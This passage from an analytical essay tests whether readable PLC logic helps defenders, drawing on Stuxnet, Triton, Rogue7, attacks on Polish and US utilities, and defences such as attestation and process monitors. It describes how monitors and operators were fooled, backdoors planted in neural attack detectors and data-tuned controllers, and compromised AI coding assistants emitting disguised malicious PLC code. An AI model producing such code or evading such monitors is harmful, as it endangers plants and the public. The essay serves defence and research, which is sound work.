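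Dragos did not describe any changes to the control logic. By reading that logic, investigators could have learned how the controllers should respond to a measurement, but not that the measurement was false or where a command had come from. They would have needed network traffic records and an independent temperature reading to establish those things. The lack of heat clearly showed that something had gone wrong, but not that an attack had caused it.

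Firmware mattered even more in Poland. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that at least 30 of the farms lost communication with the companies that run the local grids. The farms kept generating electricity and the national grid stayed stable, but CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk.

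The attackers damaged remote terminal units, the devices that pass measurements and commands between a site and a distant control room. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* also lists corrupted firmware and destroyed data on operator displays. Grid operators could not monitor or control the farms as intended, which clearly indicated a problem.

Readable control logic would have been little use against this attack on firmware. Vendors supply firmware as compiled code, which plant engineers do not normally read. Engineers can compare its hash with that of the vendor's original, as they would with a file of model weights. If the firmware is badly corrupted, they may also be unable to retrieve the control program from the device, even if that program is readable.

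CERT Polska attributed the Polish attack to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### The cases by place of tampering

The table lists the lockouts at US water utilities separately from the one victim that found altered project files, because the tampering was in different places.

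| Place of tampering | Case | First sign in published accounts | What reading the program added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and operator display | Unitronics PLCs, 2023 | A message from the intruders | Could show that the plant's own logic had gone |
| Program and operator display | FBI advisory, 2026 | Not published | Showed that added logic overrode safety instructions |
| Program | One US water-attack victim, 2026 | Discrepancies in ladder logic | Exposed the tampering |
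| Settings | Lockouts at US water utilities, 2026 | Loss of monitoring or control | Nothing |
| Settings | US water facilities, 2024 | Not published | Nothing reported |
| Commands, measurements and firmware | FrostyGoop, Lviv, 2024 | Loss of heating | Nothing reported |
| Firmware and operator display | Polish energy sites, 2025 | Loss of communication | Nothing reported |

Intruders altered the program in three of the table's seven rows, so premise 1 holds for only some attacks. Including Stuxnet and Triton, two older attacks that changed code in controllers, would raise that share. The share could be smaller if we count victims instead of rows, because the July 2026 lockouts hit dozens of utilities and the FBI and EPA say only that "at least one" organisation had altered project files.

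Neither count measures how common each kind of tampering is, because the published cases are a biased sample. They exclude undetected tampering, and some kinds are much easier to detect than others. Suppose that in one year intruders lock staff out of 100 PLCs and quietly alter the logic in another 100. The owners notice and report every lockout but only 10 of the logic changes. Public reports would then cover 110 incidents, and only about 9% of them would involve altered logic, although the true share was half.

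Those numbers are invented, but several of the real attacks were disclosed late or never fully disclosed. CERT Polska's first report covered one combined heat and power plant. In August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on another such plant, also in December 2025. In Minnesota, attackers disrupted utilities in more than 30 communities, but Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* names only four cities that had publicly disclosed attacks.

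The bias probably makes changes to the program look rarer than they are, since a careful change, unlike a lockout, can go unnoticed for months. That would make premise 1 more accurate than the table suggests. It would do less to support the wider case for a mandate, because the PLCs in these campaigns already ran ladder logic. Any undetected change in one of them is in a program that an engineer could have read, and either nobody read it or whoever did saw nothing wrong.

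## When the program on screen is not the program running

A change can also stay hidden when the program an engineer reads is not the one the PLC runs. Engineers see a PLC's program only through workstation software, which requests the program and draws whatever the PLC sends back as rungs on a screen. Premise 2, that defenders read what runs, depends on every step of this process. Malware has interfered with the process in at least one real attack, and researchers have found widely used PLCs in which it can fail even if the engineer's workstation is free of malware.

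### Stuxnet and the cleaned program

Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, attacked Siemens PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's centrifuges had rotors that spun so fast that the wrong speed or too much gas pressure could break them. The security company Symantec wrote in the February 2011 version of its Stuxnet dossier that the malware was meant to change the PLCs' programs and hide the changes from the plant's operators.

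The Stuxnet code that hid the changes ran on the engineering workstation. If an engineer opened a part of the program that Stuxnet had altered, the workstation showed a cleaned version. Parts that Stuxnet had added did not appear in the list of program parts. If the engineer sent a fresh copy of an altered part to the PLC, Stuxnet altered that copy on the way, so reinstalling a known-good program from the same workstation would not have repaired the PLC.

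On the example tank, the PLC would be running

pump = NOT low OR pump

while the engineer's screen still showed the original rung, with AND NOT high at the end. Careful reading would only make the engineer more confident that the program was fine. Comparing hashes on that workstation would give the same false reassurance, because it would be comparing one clean copy with another.

Symantec found all of the hiding code on the workstation, so an engineer who connected a clean computer to the PLC would probably have seen the malicious code. Legible logic could have helped at Natanz, but only if somebody had read it using equipment that Stuxnet did not control.

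The process also looked normal to operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control room and any alarm software while it closed valves to build up gas pressure in the centrifuges. The later attack changed the speed of the rotors. In one run, it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. In another, about a month later, it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes.

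Symantec and Langner disagree about how the later attack, on speed, kept the displays looking normal. Symantec reports that Stuxnet recorded normal speeds and played them back. Langner argues that only the pressure attack used playback. In the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's own program, which updated the speeds in the PLC's memory, so any display would have kept showing the last normal values. Either way, operators would have seen the constant speed they expected.

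Langner's account of the pressure attack raises another problem for premise 2. The plant's own program kept running throughout and computed sensible responses to the replayed readings, but its commands never reached the valves. The same attack on the tank would leave the original rung intact and running in every scan cycle, with other code between it and the pump. An engineer could confirm that the text on the screen matched the program in the PLC and still be wrong about what controlled the pump.

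Nobody is known to have discovered Stuxnet by reading a control program. An unidentified person submitted an early version to a malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. The later version spread much more aggressively between Windows computers, and a Belarusian antivirus company came across it in 2010. Langner thinks plant staff could have found the speed attack themselves. The workstation's diagnostics could have shown that the PLC had stopped running its normal program for up to an hour, and anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop. Langner also cautions that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so its effect at Natanz remains unclear.

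### Triton, beneath the safety program

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system at a Saudi petrochemical complex, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea. Their malware, Triton, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers.

ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that uses another name for Triton, explains that the malware changed the working copy of the safety controller's firmware, which runs from memory. The safety program that engineers write runs on top of the firmware, so they could have read a true copy of that program and found it correct. Checking the permanent copy of the firmware would not have revealed the change either, because it is stored in a chip that nobody can rewrite and the attackers had not altered it.

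Code that exists only in memory also disappears when the power goes off, which may be why investigators missed their first chance to find Triton. One Saturday in June 2017, a Triconex unit shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, said Schneider attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Schneider disputes this and told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, which wiped their memory, and that its own tests found no fault in them. E&E News, by contrast, reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant.

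In both accounts, experts examined the equipment, found no sign of an attack and let the plant restart, and the attackers remained in the network for two more months.

On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. E&E News reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the investigators searched more widely and found unexpected network traffic to the engineering workstations, then the Triton files. Attackers had compromised at least six safety controllers.

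According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the attackers' Triton malware caused an anomaly that the safety controllers detected, and they shut the plant down. In Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, Andrew Kling of Schneider describes the anomaly as a failed comparison inside the safety system and says that without the shutdown the malware might have stayed there for years. This internal consistency check exposed tampering that neither the operators' screens nor a laboratory examination had revealed. It didn't depend on anyone reading the safety program, so it would have worked the same way whatever language the program was written in.

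Schneider closed the vulnerability in a controller version released in June 2018. In 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions.

### PLCs that can store one program and run another

With Stuxnet, a clean workstation would probably have shown the program running on the PLC, but it would not help if the PLC itself held a readable program that differed from its running code.

Researchers at Tel Aviv University and the Technion demonstrated this in 2019 on a Siemens S7-1500, then the company's newest generation of PLC, in work they called Rogue7. An engineer who examined the code from the PLC would see only the legitimate source while different code ran in the background, according to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU and Technion researchers wrest control*. Siemens' advisory, *Vulnerabilities in SIMATIC S7-1200 and SIMATIC S7-1500 CPU Families* (2019), confirms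 that the source stored on these PLCs can differ from the code they run.

The updates fixed another flaw in the same advisory, which concerned network messages, but when Siemens last revised the advisory, in August 2022, it still listed the updated versions as affected by the mismatch between source and running code. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Use Rogue Engineering Stations to Target Siemens PLCs* quotes the researchers as saying that their main findings resulted from design choices, not from flaws that Siemens could quickly patch. Siemens recommended restricting network access to the PLCs and turning on a feature that blocks unauthorised changes.

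Both measures should make tampering less likely, but they do little to help someone investigate a suspected intrusion, because the displayed source would still not prove what the PLC had been running. The problem could affect many plants, since SecurityWeek says Siemens reportedly holds over 30% of the world PLC market.

In 2022 two advisories from the US agency CISA described a similar weakness in Rockwell Automation's products. According to *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers*, the programming software stored the readable program and the compiled code in separate places, so one could change without the other. *Rockwell Automation Studio 5000 Logix Designer* describes a flaw on the workstation that could let an intruder add code to a controller without the user being able to detect it.

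CISA gave the mismatch between readable and compiled code the maximum severity score of 10, while Siemens scored the mismatch in its own products at 5.3. For an engineer who relies on the screen, the two are about equally bad. The scores differ largely because CISA assumed an attacker could do serious harm to the whole system, whereas Siemens counted only a small loss of integrity in the program.

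Rockwell Automation's *Logix Controllers May Allow for Unauthorized Code Injection* (2022) was still marked "Corrected: No" when the company updated it in April 2026, although workarounds were available. The company did not list the flaw as known to be exploited, and Rogue7 was a laboratory demonstration. These findings show that an engineer cannot assume the program on screen matches the one running just because it came straight from the PLC, though they do not show how often plants run hidden code.

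### Thompson's argument about compilers

According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Vulnerabilities in Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers* (2022), the workstation flaw could let malicious code enter the program during compilation, when the software turned readable logic into the binary. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described the general problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

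Thompson starts with a compiler that adds hidden instructions whenever it compiles one particular program. Someone who reads that program's source will find nothing wrong, but they could still find the trick in the compiler's source. However, a compiler is also a program, and is usually compiled by an older copy of itself. So Thompson has the tampered compiler recognise its own source too, and add the trick to every new copy. The attacker can then delete the trick from the compiler's source, which leaves all the source code clean even though every new compiler still contains the trick.

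For the tank, this would mean an engineer could read the rung and all the source code of the PLC vendor's compiler, find both correct, and still send the PLC a binary without the high-level cutoff. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

The argument proves that reading the source code is not enough to detect tampering. The change may still be detectable, because the extra or missing instructions are in the binary. A specialist can analyse the binary directly, but this is slow and requires skills that few plants have on site.

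Another defense is to build the same program independently. David A. Wheeler developed a version of this for compilers, known as diverse double-compiling. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, though its binary will look different. The defender then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compiling the same source always gives the same output, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's binary exactly. To escape detection, the attacker would need to have tampered with both compilers in matching ways.

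Few plants could do this for a PLC, since it requires the source code of the vendor's compiler and a second compiler for the same language and device. Adepu, Brasser and colleagues note in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* that PLC compilers are usually proprietary and specific to one manufacturer. If the vendor's software produces the same output each time, a plant could more easily compile its project file on two separately maintained workstations and compare the binaries. A difference would point to tampering on one of the workstations. If the vendor had shipped a compromised compiler to both, the binaries would match and the comparison would not reveal the compromise.

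Neural controllers have the same problem, as ImpNet showed by inserting a backdoor during compilation. So Thompson's argument doesn't favor either kind of controller, though it does weaken the claim that legible controllers are safe because people can read them.

### Signed programs and physical switches

A digital signature lets a PLC check where a program came from without anyone reading the program. The engineer's workstation hashes the finished program and encodes the hash with a private key. The PLC holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone has changed the program since the engineer signed it, the check fails and the PLC refuses to load it. An engineer can sign a file of neural network weights the same way.

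A signature proves only that somebody with the key approved the program. ICS-CERT noted that later Triconex models supported signing, but called it at best a stop-gap because the signing certificates were on the programming workstation. An intruder who controlled that workstation could have signed a malicious program. Keeping the key elsewhere, such as on a card held by a second engineer, would make this harder, but not if that engineer approved whatever the compromised workstation displayed. Signing would also have done nothing about a change like Triton's once it was in memory, unless the controller kept checking its memory after loading the program.

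A physical switch is a simpler defense. Triconex controllers have a key that engineers must turn to "program" before they can load anything. E&E News reports that at Petro Rabigh, the attackers could overwrite only the controllers whose keys had been left in that position. Turning the keys back could have kept Triton out at almost no cost.

Plants can't easily keep the key out of the "program" position all the time, because engineers sometimes have to update the safety program as the plant changes. And according to ICS-CERT, once Triton was in a controller, turning the key back did not cut off the attackers' access to it. The FBI recommends that operator displays show an alarm whenever the key is in the "program" position, and that plants track who holds the keys. In effect, the alarm marks the periods when someone could have changed the program. After an incident, investigators could use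 a log of those periods to narrow down when tampering took place, though the log would not show what anyone had loaded.

### Attestation by prediction

Signing and switches control what goes into a PLC, while attestation provides evidence of what it is running afterwards. In the usual design, a protected part of the device measures the software and signs the result, so that malware in the rest of the device can't forge it. Many PLCs in use have no such part, and their vendors don't give plants access to the firmware.

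*Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proposes getting round this by checking the PLC's behaviour. The researchers began with faithful offline copies of the PLC programs. They traced how information flows through each program to find the inputs that mattered most, ran the copies on many combinations of those inputs, and recorded the outputs. Then they trained neural networks to predict the outputs from the inputs. In the plant, a separate computer feeds the PLC's current inputs to the network and compares the predicted commands with those the PLC actually gives.

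Suppose the water in the tank has just reached the 90-gallon mark and the pump is running. The original rung turns the pump off, so the network predicts "off". The altered rung leaves it on, and the mismatch raises an alarm about five gallons before the float switch would act. While the level is below 90 gallons, both rungs give the same command, so there is no mismatch to detect.

The researchers tested the method on a six-stage water treatment testbed. The networks predicted the commands with nearly 100% accuracy, and the method detected all 120 effective changes the researchers made to the PLC code. If those 120 were a random sample of harmful changes, the true miss rate could still be up to about 2.5% (at 95% confidence). But attackers don't choose their changes at random, and one who wanted to stay hidden could prefer a change that rarely affects the commands. The researchers also tried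 to alter the code and mislead the prediction networks at the same time, but found that keeping the two consistent was not practically possible.

This is an odd result for supporters of a legibility mandate. A neural network that nobody can read checks a readable ladder program without anyone seeing the program. The researchers present this as an advantage, because the plant can keep its PLC code private. A plant could check a neural controller in much the same way, by running a known-good copy of its weights on a second computer and comparing the two sets of commands.

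Attestation by prediction has two requirements, even when defenders can read the program. The offline copy must be clean, since a network trained on an altered program will predict the altered behaviour. The inputs and commands that reach the checking computer must also be genuine. During the pressure attack at Natanz, the plant's program responded correctly to replayed sensor readings, so comparing its inputs and outputs would have found nothing wrong.

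### Monitors that check the physical process

A process monitor can detect false readings by comparing them with readings from elsewhere in the plant. Water that leaves one tank has to arrive somewhere else, and an attacker who controls one PLC may not control the sensors at the other end of the pipe.

Adepu and colleagues built a monitor on this principle in 2020. It combines the control logic of all the PLCs in a plant into one program and runs it on a separate computer, together with a model of the physical process. The PLCs report their sensor readings and commands. From the current state of the plant, the monitor calculates which commands would be legitimate and what the sensors should show next. It raises an alarm if the reports differ too much from what it calculated.

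Suppose the pump fills the example tank from a reservoir that a second PLC measures. An altered PLC keeps the pump running past 90 gallons but reports that the pump is off and the tank level is steady. The second PLC reports that the reservoir level is still falling. No legitimate sequence of commands explains both reports, so at least one of the PLCs or sensors must be wrong. The monitor can detect this conflict without information about how the attacker caused it and without relying on the program that the altered PLC displays.

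Adepu and colleagues tested the monitor on a real water treatment testbed. It detected all the attacks they tried, including some that earlier methods had missed, and gave no false alarms at its normal thresholds. The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled only one or a few PLCs and that the connection between the PLCs and the monitor was secure. The monitor would probably miss an unauthorised but valid change of set point, like those at the US water facilities in 2024, if both it and the PLC received the new set point, because they would then calculate the same commands.

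This design uses the plant's control logic, which engineers normally have in source form. The monitor only has to run that logic, and people don't have to understand it, so a neural controller's weights would also work for that part of the simulation. The physical model is the harder part, and it is equally hard for both kinds of controller.

Other monitors use no control logic and learn from records what normal operation looks like. The usual test is a dataset from SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes work from 2024 in which Venugopalan, Adepu and Mathuros at the University of Bristol ran two detectors on SWaT's 946,722 records. One was a neural network and the other a statistical method that looks for extreme values. Together they found 40 of the 41 anomalies.

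The statistical detector found more attacks than the neural network but also raised more false alarms. The neural network found all but one of the attacks that the statistical detector missed. Using both therefore finds more attacks, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

The number of false alarms could decide whether operators take the alarms seriously. Attacks accounted for about 5.8% of the records, which leaves roughly 892,000 normal ones. If the combined detectors wrongly flagged one normal record in a thousand, they would produce about 890 false alarms. At one record a second, that would be around 80 a day. The rate is invented, but it shows how detectors could find 40 of 41 attacks and still raise many false alarms.

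The Bristol researchers added software that estimates which components caused each alarm, which could help an engineer find the right pump or valve much sooner. The engineer would still have to find out whether the cause was an altered program, a false reading or a worn part. A readable program would help, because the engineer could work out what the PLC should have done with the readings it received.

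Learned monitors also have to keep up with changes in normal operation. The valve movements that surprised operators at ENEOS might well have set off a monitor trained on older records. A ladder program that stays the same for years would be easier to monitor, but more because it is stable than because it is readable.

### Backdoors in the monitors

A learned monitor has weights and training data of its own, so an attacker can tamper with it too. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on a common type of neural detector. The detector learns to reproduce normal sensor and actuator values. It raises an alarm when it reproduces the current values badly, because they are then probably abnormal.

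Walita and colleagues planted backdoors in such detectors during training and tested them on 14 attacks in a dataset based on a medium-sized water network with seven storage tanks and 11 pumps. The most effective backdoor reduced average recall, the share of attack records that a detector flags, from about 0.67 without the trigger to 0.19 with it. For some attacks, it hid every attack record.

The backdoors were meant to leave the detector's ordinary performance unchanged, so operators who tested a new detector on known attacks might find nothing wrong. An attacker would need influence over the detector's training, which an insider or a supplier might have. Detectors are always customised to the plant they monitor, and outside vendors often train them.

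Walita and colleagues tested one family of detectors on one dataset, so their figures do not apply to every learned monitor. Still, their result weakens the case for keeping a readable PLC and relying on a neural monitor to check it. A legibility mandate that covered only controllers would not apply to that monitor, even though the plant might depend on it to find tampering. The monitor that Adepu and colleagues built is less exposed to this problem because its main parts are the plant's own control logic and a physical model, and engineers can inspect both.

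The prediction networks used for attestation fall somewhere in between. Defenders can generate the training data by running a trusted program instead of relying on plant records or a supplier. But the attempt to mislead the networks involved interfering with them only after training, so it does not show that they would resist a backdoor planted during training.

### What reading adds to these defences

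All of these defences compare the controller with a reference. A signature check compares the program with the approved version. Attestation compares commands with those of an offline copy, and process monitors compare readings with a model or past records. If the reference already contained harmful logic, the controller can pass every comparison while doing harm.

Suppose a contractor leaves `AND NOT high` out of the tank's rung before the first version goes into service. The signature is valid, and both a prediction network trained on that program and a monitor that simulates it predict that the pump will keep running past 90 gallons. An engineer who reads the rung before signing it can see that nothing stops the pump. Legibility helps most here because reading checks the reference itself. Testing against a written requirement could also catch the error, whether the controller is neural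 or readable.

Reading adds fewer detections once a plant uses attestation, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier invented figures, half of all tampering was in the program, and readers found 24 cases in every 100. If 40 of the 50 program cases happen after the plant has stored its reference copy, and attestation detects all 40, ten remain in which the harmful logic was in the reference from the start. If readers spot the harm in 60% of those, as before, they find six cases that attestation misses, compared with 24 in the earlier example. Reading can also help to explain the 40 that attestation detects.

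Without the other defences, reading a PLC's program can't establish much if an intruder may have reached the device. The engineer might be looking at a cleaned copy, as at Natanz, or at the right program running on altered firmware, as at Petro Rabigh. In an investigation, the sensible order is to recover the running code by a route the intruder is unlikely to have controlled, preserve the memory before anyone cuts the power, and only then read the logic. If a mandate required readable programs but no proof that they match the running code, investigators could end up reading a program that the plant wasn't using.

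## When harmful logic is in plain view and still missed

Premise 3, that a trained reader recognises harmful logic, can fail even when the program being read is certainly the one that is running. An engineer may read all of it and still approve it, because it is long or because no single line or number is harmful by itself.

### How often reviewers find planted flaws

The most direct test, which used ladder logic, was very small. In *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017) coined the term "ladder logic bomb" for malicious logic inside an otherwise ordinary control program, which often does nothing until some condition is met. They ran a contest in which teams from universities and industry connected to a real PLC and looked for three pieces of malicious or faulty logic. Of the five teams that counted, one found all three, one found one,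 and three found none, for a total of four out of 15 possible finds.

The teams had a big advantage over a plant engineer in knowing that each program contained something to find. But not all of them knew ladder logic well, and they weren't working on their own plant. Five teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. If one team in five finds everything, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Still, the contest is hard to reconcile with the idea that malicious logic is obvious to anyone who can read the notation. Only one team found the malicious logic inside an Add-On Instruction, the kind of reusable module that the FBI and its partners now tell plants to check.

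In the earlier invented example, readers spot the harm in 60% of the altered programs they read, and so catch 24 of every 100 cases of tampering. If they spotted it in only four of every 15 programs, they would catch about 11.

Studies of ordinary software are larger. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review a code change with two planted flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and an encryption method that experts advise against. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience, and about two-thirds said they reviewed code every day.

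Among reviewers with no special instructions, 3% found one flaw and 21% found the other. When Braz and colleagues told reviewers to look for security problems, those figures rose to about 46% and 62%. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the two flaws.

The effect of the instruction may be the most useful finding for a legibility mandate. An investigator after an incident already suspects tampering, like the reviewers who had been told to look. An engineer approving a routine change is more like the reviewers who had not been told. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on in a review. Reading the logic should therefore work much better after an incident than before one, although about half of the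 forewarned reviewers still missed one of the flaws.

It's unclear how well these rates carry over to control programs. Plant engineers know what their equipment should do, which ought to help them. But the flaws in the web studies resembled ordinary mistakes, while an attacker has a reason to make harmful logic look normal. *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (2026) reports that compromised AI coding assistants produced malicious PLC code that was more than 95% similar to harmless code and passed quality validation. Software measured that similarity, so it is only indirect evidence of what an engineer would notice.

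Govil and colleagues built a tool to address this rather than proposing more careful reading. It regularly fetches the program from the PLC, compares it with an approved copy in a central store, and shows an engineer any differences. The engineer can then judge one changed rung, which is far easier than judging a whole program.

### A backdoor in three or four numbers

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a paper from the 2026 USENIX Security conference, put backdoors into controllers so short that an engineer could memorise them. Some were PID controllers, with three gains. The others were linear-quadratic regulators (LQR), which multiply each measured error by a fixed gain and add up the results. The LQR controller for cruise control used four measurements, so it looked like this:

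acceleration = a × distance error + b × relative speed error + c × acceleration error + d × accumulated distance error

The controller consists of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and is legible. The harm comes from how the car and the controller together respond to one particular rhythm of input, not from any of the four numbers on its own.

Burbano and colleagues produced these gains by tampering with the recorded data that software used to calculate them. The first approved version of the controller was therefore already harmful, and comparing it with a stored copy would show no difference. The attack isn't limited to neural controllers, so a mandate that excluded them would not prevent it wherever software tunes PID or LQR gains from recorded data. Loops that engineers tune by hand are not exposed in the same way.

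All the tests were on vehicles, not plants. In simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, a strong trigger made the backdoored car crash in 100% of runs with either a PID or an LQR controller. A weaker trigger caused a crash in 33% of runs with PID and 78% with LQR. Cars with clean controllers never crashed.

In simulated lane keeping, the trigger pushed 62% of the backdoored car's width into the opposing lane under PID and 43% under LQR. The clean cars stayed in their lane by design, because Burbano and colleagues had set the trigger to the strength at which a clean car just touches the line. The crash results were not fixed in advance this way. Small robot cars in a laboratory gave similar results to the cruise control simulations. The backdoored car crashed in half of the trials with the weakest trigger and in all trials with stronger ones,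 and the clean car never crashed.

The researchers checked whether testing would reveal the backdoor by using Acero, an existing tool that searches for manoeuvres that make a self-driving car crash. Acero drives the car and records what happens, without doing any calculation with the controller's gains. In 30 runs on each controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR, although it ran for more than 15 hours per controller. At every step Acero picks the manoeuvre that brings a collision closest, and the crashes in this attack don't develop that way. The result is therefore good evidence that one kind of trial-and-error testing can miss such a backdoor, but weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find in general.

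Burbano and colleagues also did not ask any engineers to look at the gains. They do argue that changing so few parameters is easier to detect than changing a neural network, which supports premise 4. That advantage depends on having some idea of what the parameter values should be.

They also expect the attack to work on other systems with data-tuned controllers, including industrial automation, but they did not test any. A plant would probably be a harder target because an outsider can't normally influence what its sensors measure, whereas anyone can drive on the same road as the victim.

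These results, like the contest and the review studies, show that reading alone provides weak evidence that a controller is safe. Legible controllers may still be easier to check than neural ones, because engineers can check a short formula in ways other than reading it.

### Finding the dangerous rhythm by calculation

Small pushes on a playground swing build up if they come at the right rhythm and do very little otherwise. Control loops can behave the same way. A system's frequency response describes how much it magnifies or shrinks a steady rise and fall in its input at each rhythm, from very slow to very fast.

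In the tank example, the input could be the amount of water that customers draw. Suppose that each percent of pump speed adds 0.1 gallons between sensor readings, and that demand rises and falls by one gallon per reading around its average. With the earlier PID gains of 4, 0.1 and 5, the level stays within about 2.5 gallons of its set point, however quickly or slowly demand cycles.

Now suppose the first gain is 0.4 instead of 4. The effect depends on how often demand rises and falls:

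| One full rise and fall of demand | Swing in level, P = 4 | Swing in level, P = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 readings | 1.1 gallons | 1.2 gallons |
| Every 77 readings | 2.5 gallons | 23 gallons |
| Every 1,000 readings | 0.6 gallons | 0.6 gallons |

The two controllers behave almost identically at the fast and slow rhythms, but at the middle one the second controller lets the level swing between 37 and 83 gallons. A reviewer would have no reason to object to "0.4" on the page, and would find nothing wrong by testing only the fast and slow rhythms. This example is cruder than the backdoors in *BADControl*, which Burbano and colleagues designed to behave normally without the trigger. Here, an engineer who changed the set point would see the level overshoot and oscillate.

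A defender doesn't have to guess which rhythm to test. With the gains and a model of the tank, a computer can calculate the whole curve in a moment and find its highest point:

peak amplification = the largest value, over all rhythms, of (size of swing out ÷ size of swing in)

Control engineers call this the H-infinity norm and have long used it to design controllers that cope well with disturbances. Burbano and colleagues used the same norm for the attack and both of their defences.

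Their simpler defence is regularisation, which penalises large values while the software is tuning the controller. They tried a range of penalties on tampered data and reported the best result for each controller. Converted from decibels to ratios, the peaks were:

| Backdoored controller | Peak without regularisation | Peak with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| PID, cruise control | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| LQR, cruise control | 5.2 | 5.2 |
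| PID, lane keeping | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LQR, lane keeping | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation lowered three of the peaks but had no effect on the LQR cruise controller's peak. The penalty applies to the gains themselves in PID tuning, but in LQR tuning it applies to intermediate values, and a later step can still produce gains with a sharp peak.

The second defence, for LQR only, limits the peak. The tuning software picks the controller that performs best on the recorded data, out of those whose peak would stay below the limit even if somebody had altered the data. The software can't check every possible alteration because there are infinitely many, so Burbano and colleagues use a theorem from control theory to replace them all with a single condition that ordinary optimisation software can handle. In simulation, a cruise controller tuned this way on tampered data responded very much like one tuned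 on clean data without the defence.

This guarantee is far stronger than anything a reader could offer, because it covers every rhythm at once. But it holds only if the attacker's alterations are no larger than the maximum size the defender assumed. It also relies on a linear approximation of the system, in which doubling the input doubles the response. A real pump stops behaving this way once it reaches full speed.

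Both defences work during tuning, before anyone installs the controller. An investigator could calculate the same peak for a controller already in service, without a known-good copy or knowing how the gains were chosen. Burbano and colleagues did not test this for detecting backdoors, so their results don't show how many clean controllers it would flag. The investigator would also need to know what peak is too high. The backdoored PID cruise controller had a peak of only 1.5, and it still crashed every time under a strong trigger.

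A neural controller generally has no single curve to calculate, because its response to a rhythm can depend on how large the swings are and where they start. An engineer can calculate a curve that holds near one operating level, such as 60 gallons, but the backdoor might appear only at another level.

### Checking ladder logic for forbidden states

Ladder logic is mostly made of true-or-false conditions, so a peak amplification wouldn't reveal much about it. A better fit is formal verification, in which software looks for any way the program could reach a forbidden state. This is the eight-case check of the tank's rung, automated and done on a large scale.

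*Detection of Ladder Logic Bombs in PLC Control Programs* (Iacobelli, Rinieri and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 30 malicious and 30 legitimate programs and reported very high accuracy. Many of the same researchers then built a larger set, with 150 programs of each kind for a simplified water treatment plant. *PLC-Defuser* (Rinieri, Iacobelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first picks out suspicious conditions in a program and then checks whether they trigger anything harmful. The tool raised no false alarms on that set and took less than half a second per program on average.

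Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, analyse everything the program can do instead of searching for suspicious conditions. Their software lets the sensor inputs take any value in each scan cycle. It tries either to prove that the program can never reach the forbidden state, however long it runs, or to find a sequence of inputs that leads there.

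If the software checked the altered tank rung, pump = NOT low OR pump, against the requirement that the pump must be off when the high sensor is wet, it would return a single scan in which the low sensor is dry, the high sensor is wet and the pump runs. On a real tank, those readings together mean that a sensor has failed. If an engineer ruled out that combination, the shortest route to the forbidden state would take two scans. In the first, both sensors are dry and the pump starts. In the second, both are wet and the pump is still running. An investigator could use these two scans to demonstrate the harm, which would largely establish what the change does.

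The software detected all 30 malicious programs in the first set. It proved 29 of the 30 legitimate ones safe and reached no verdict on the last. On the larger set it detected 149 of 150 with no false alarms, but only in a permissive mode that approximates the parts of a program it can't translate exactly. In the stricter mode, whose proofs are more trustworthy, it detected 75. On a later, harder version of that set, even the permissive mode detected only 73 of 150 because the calculations ran out of time. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that PLC-Defuser does better on the harder programs.

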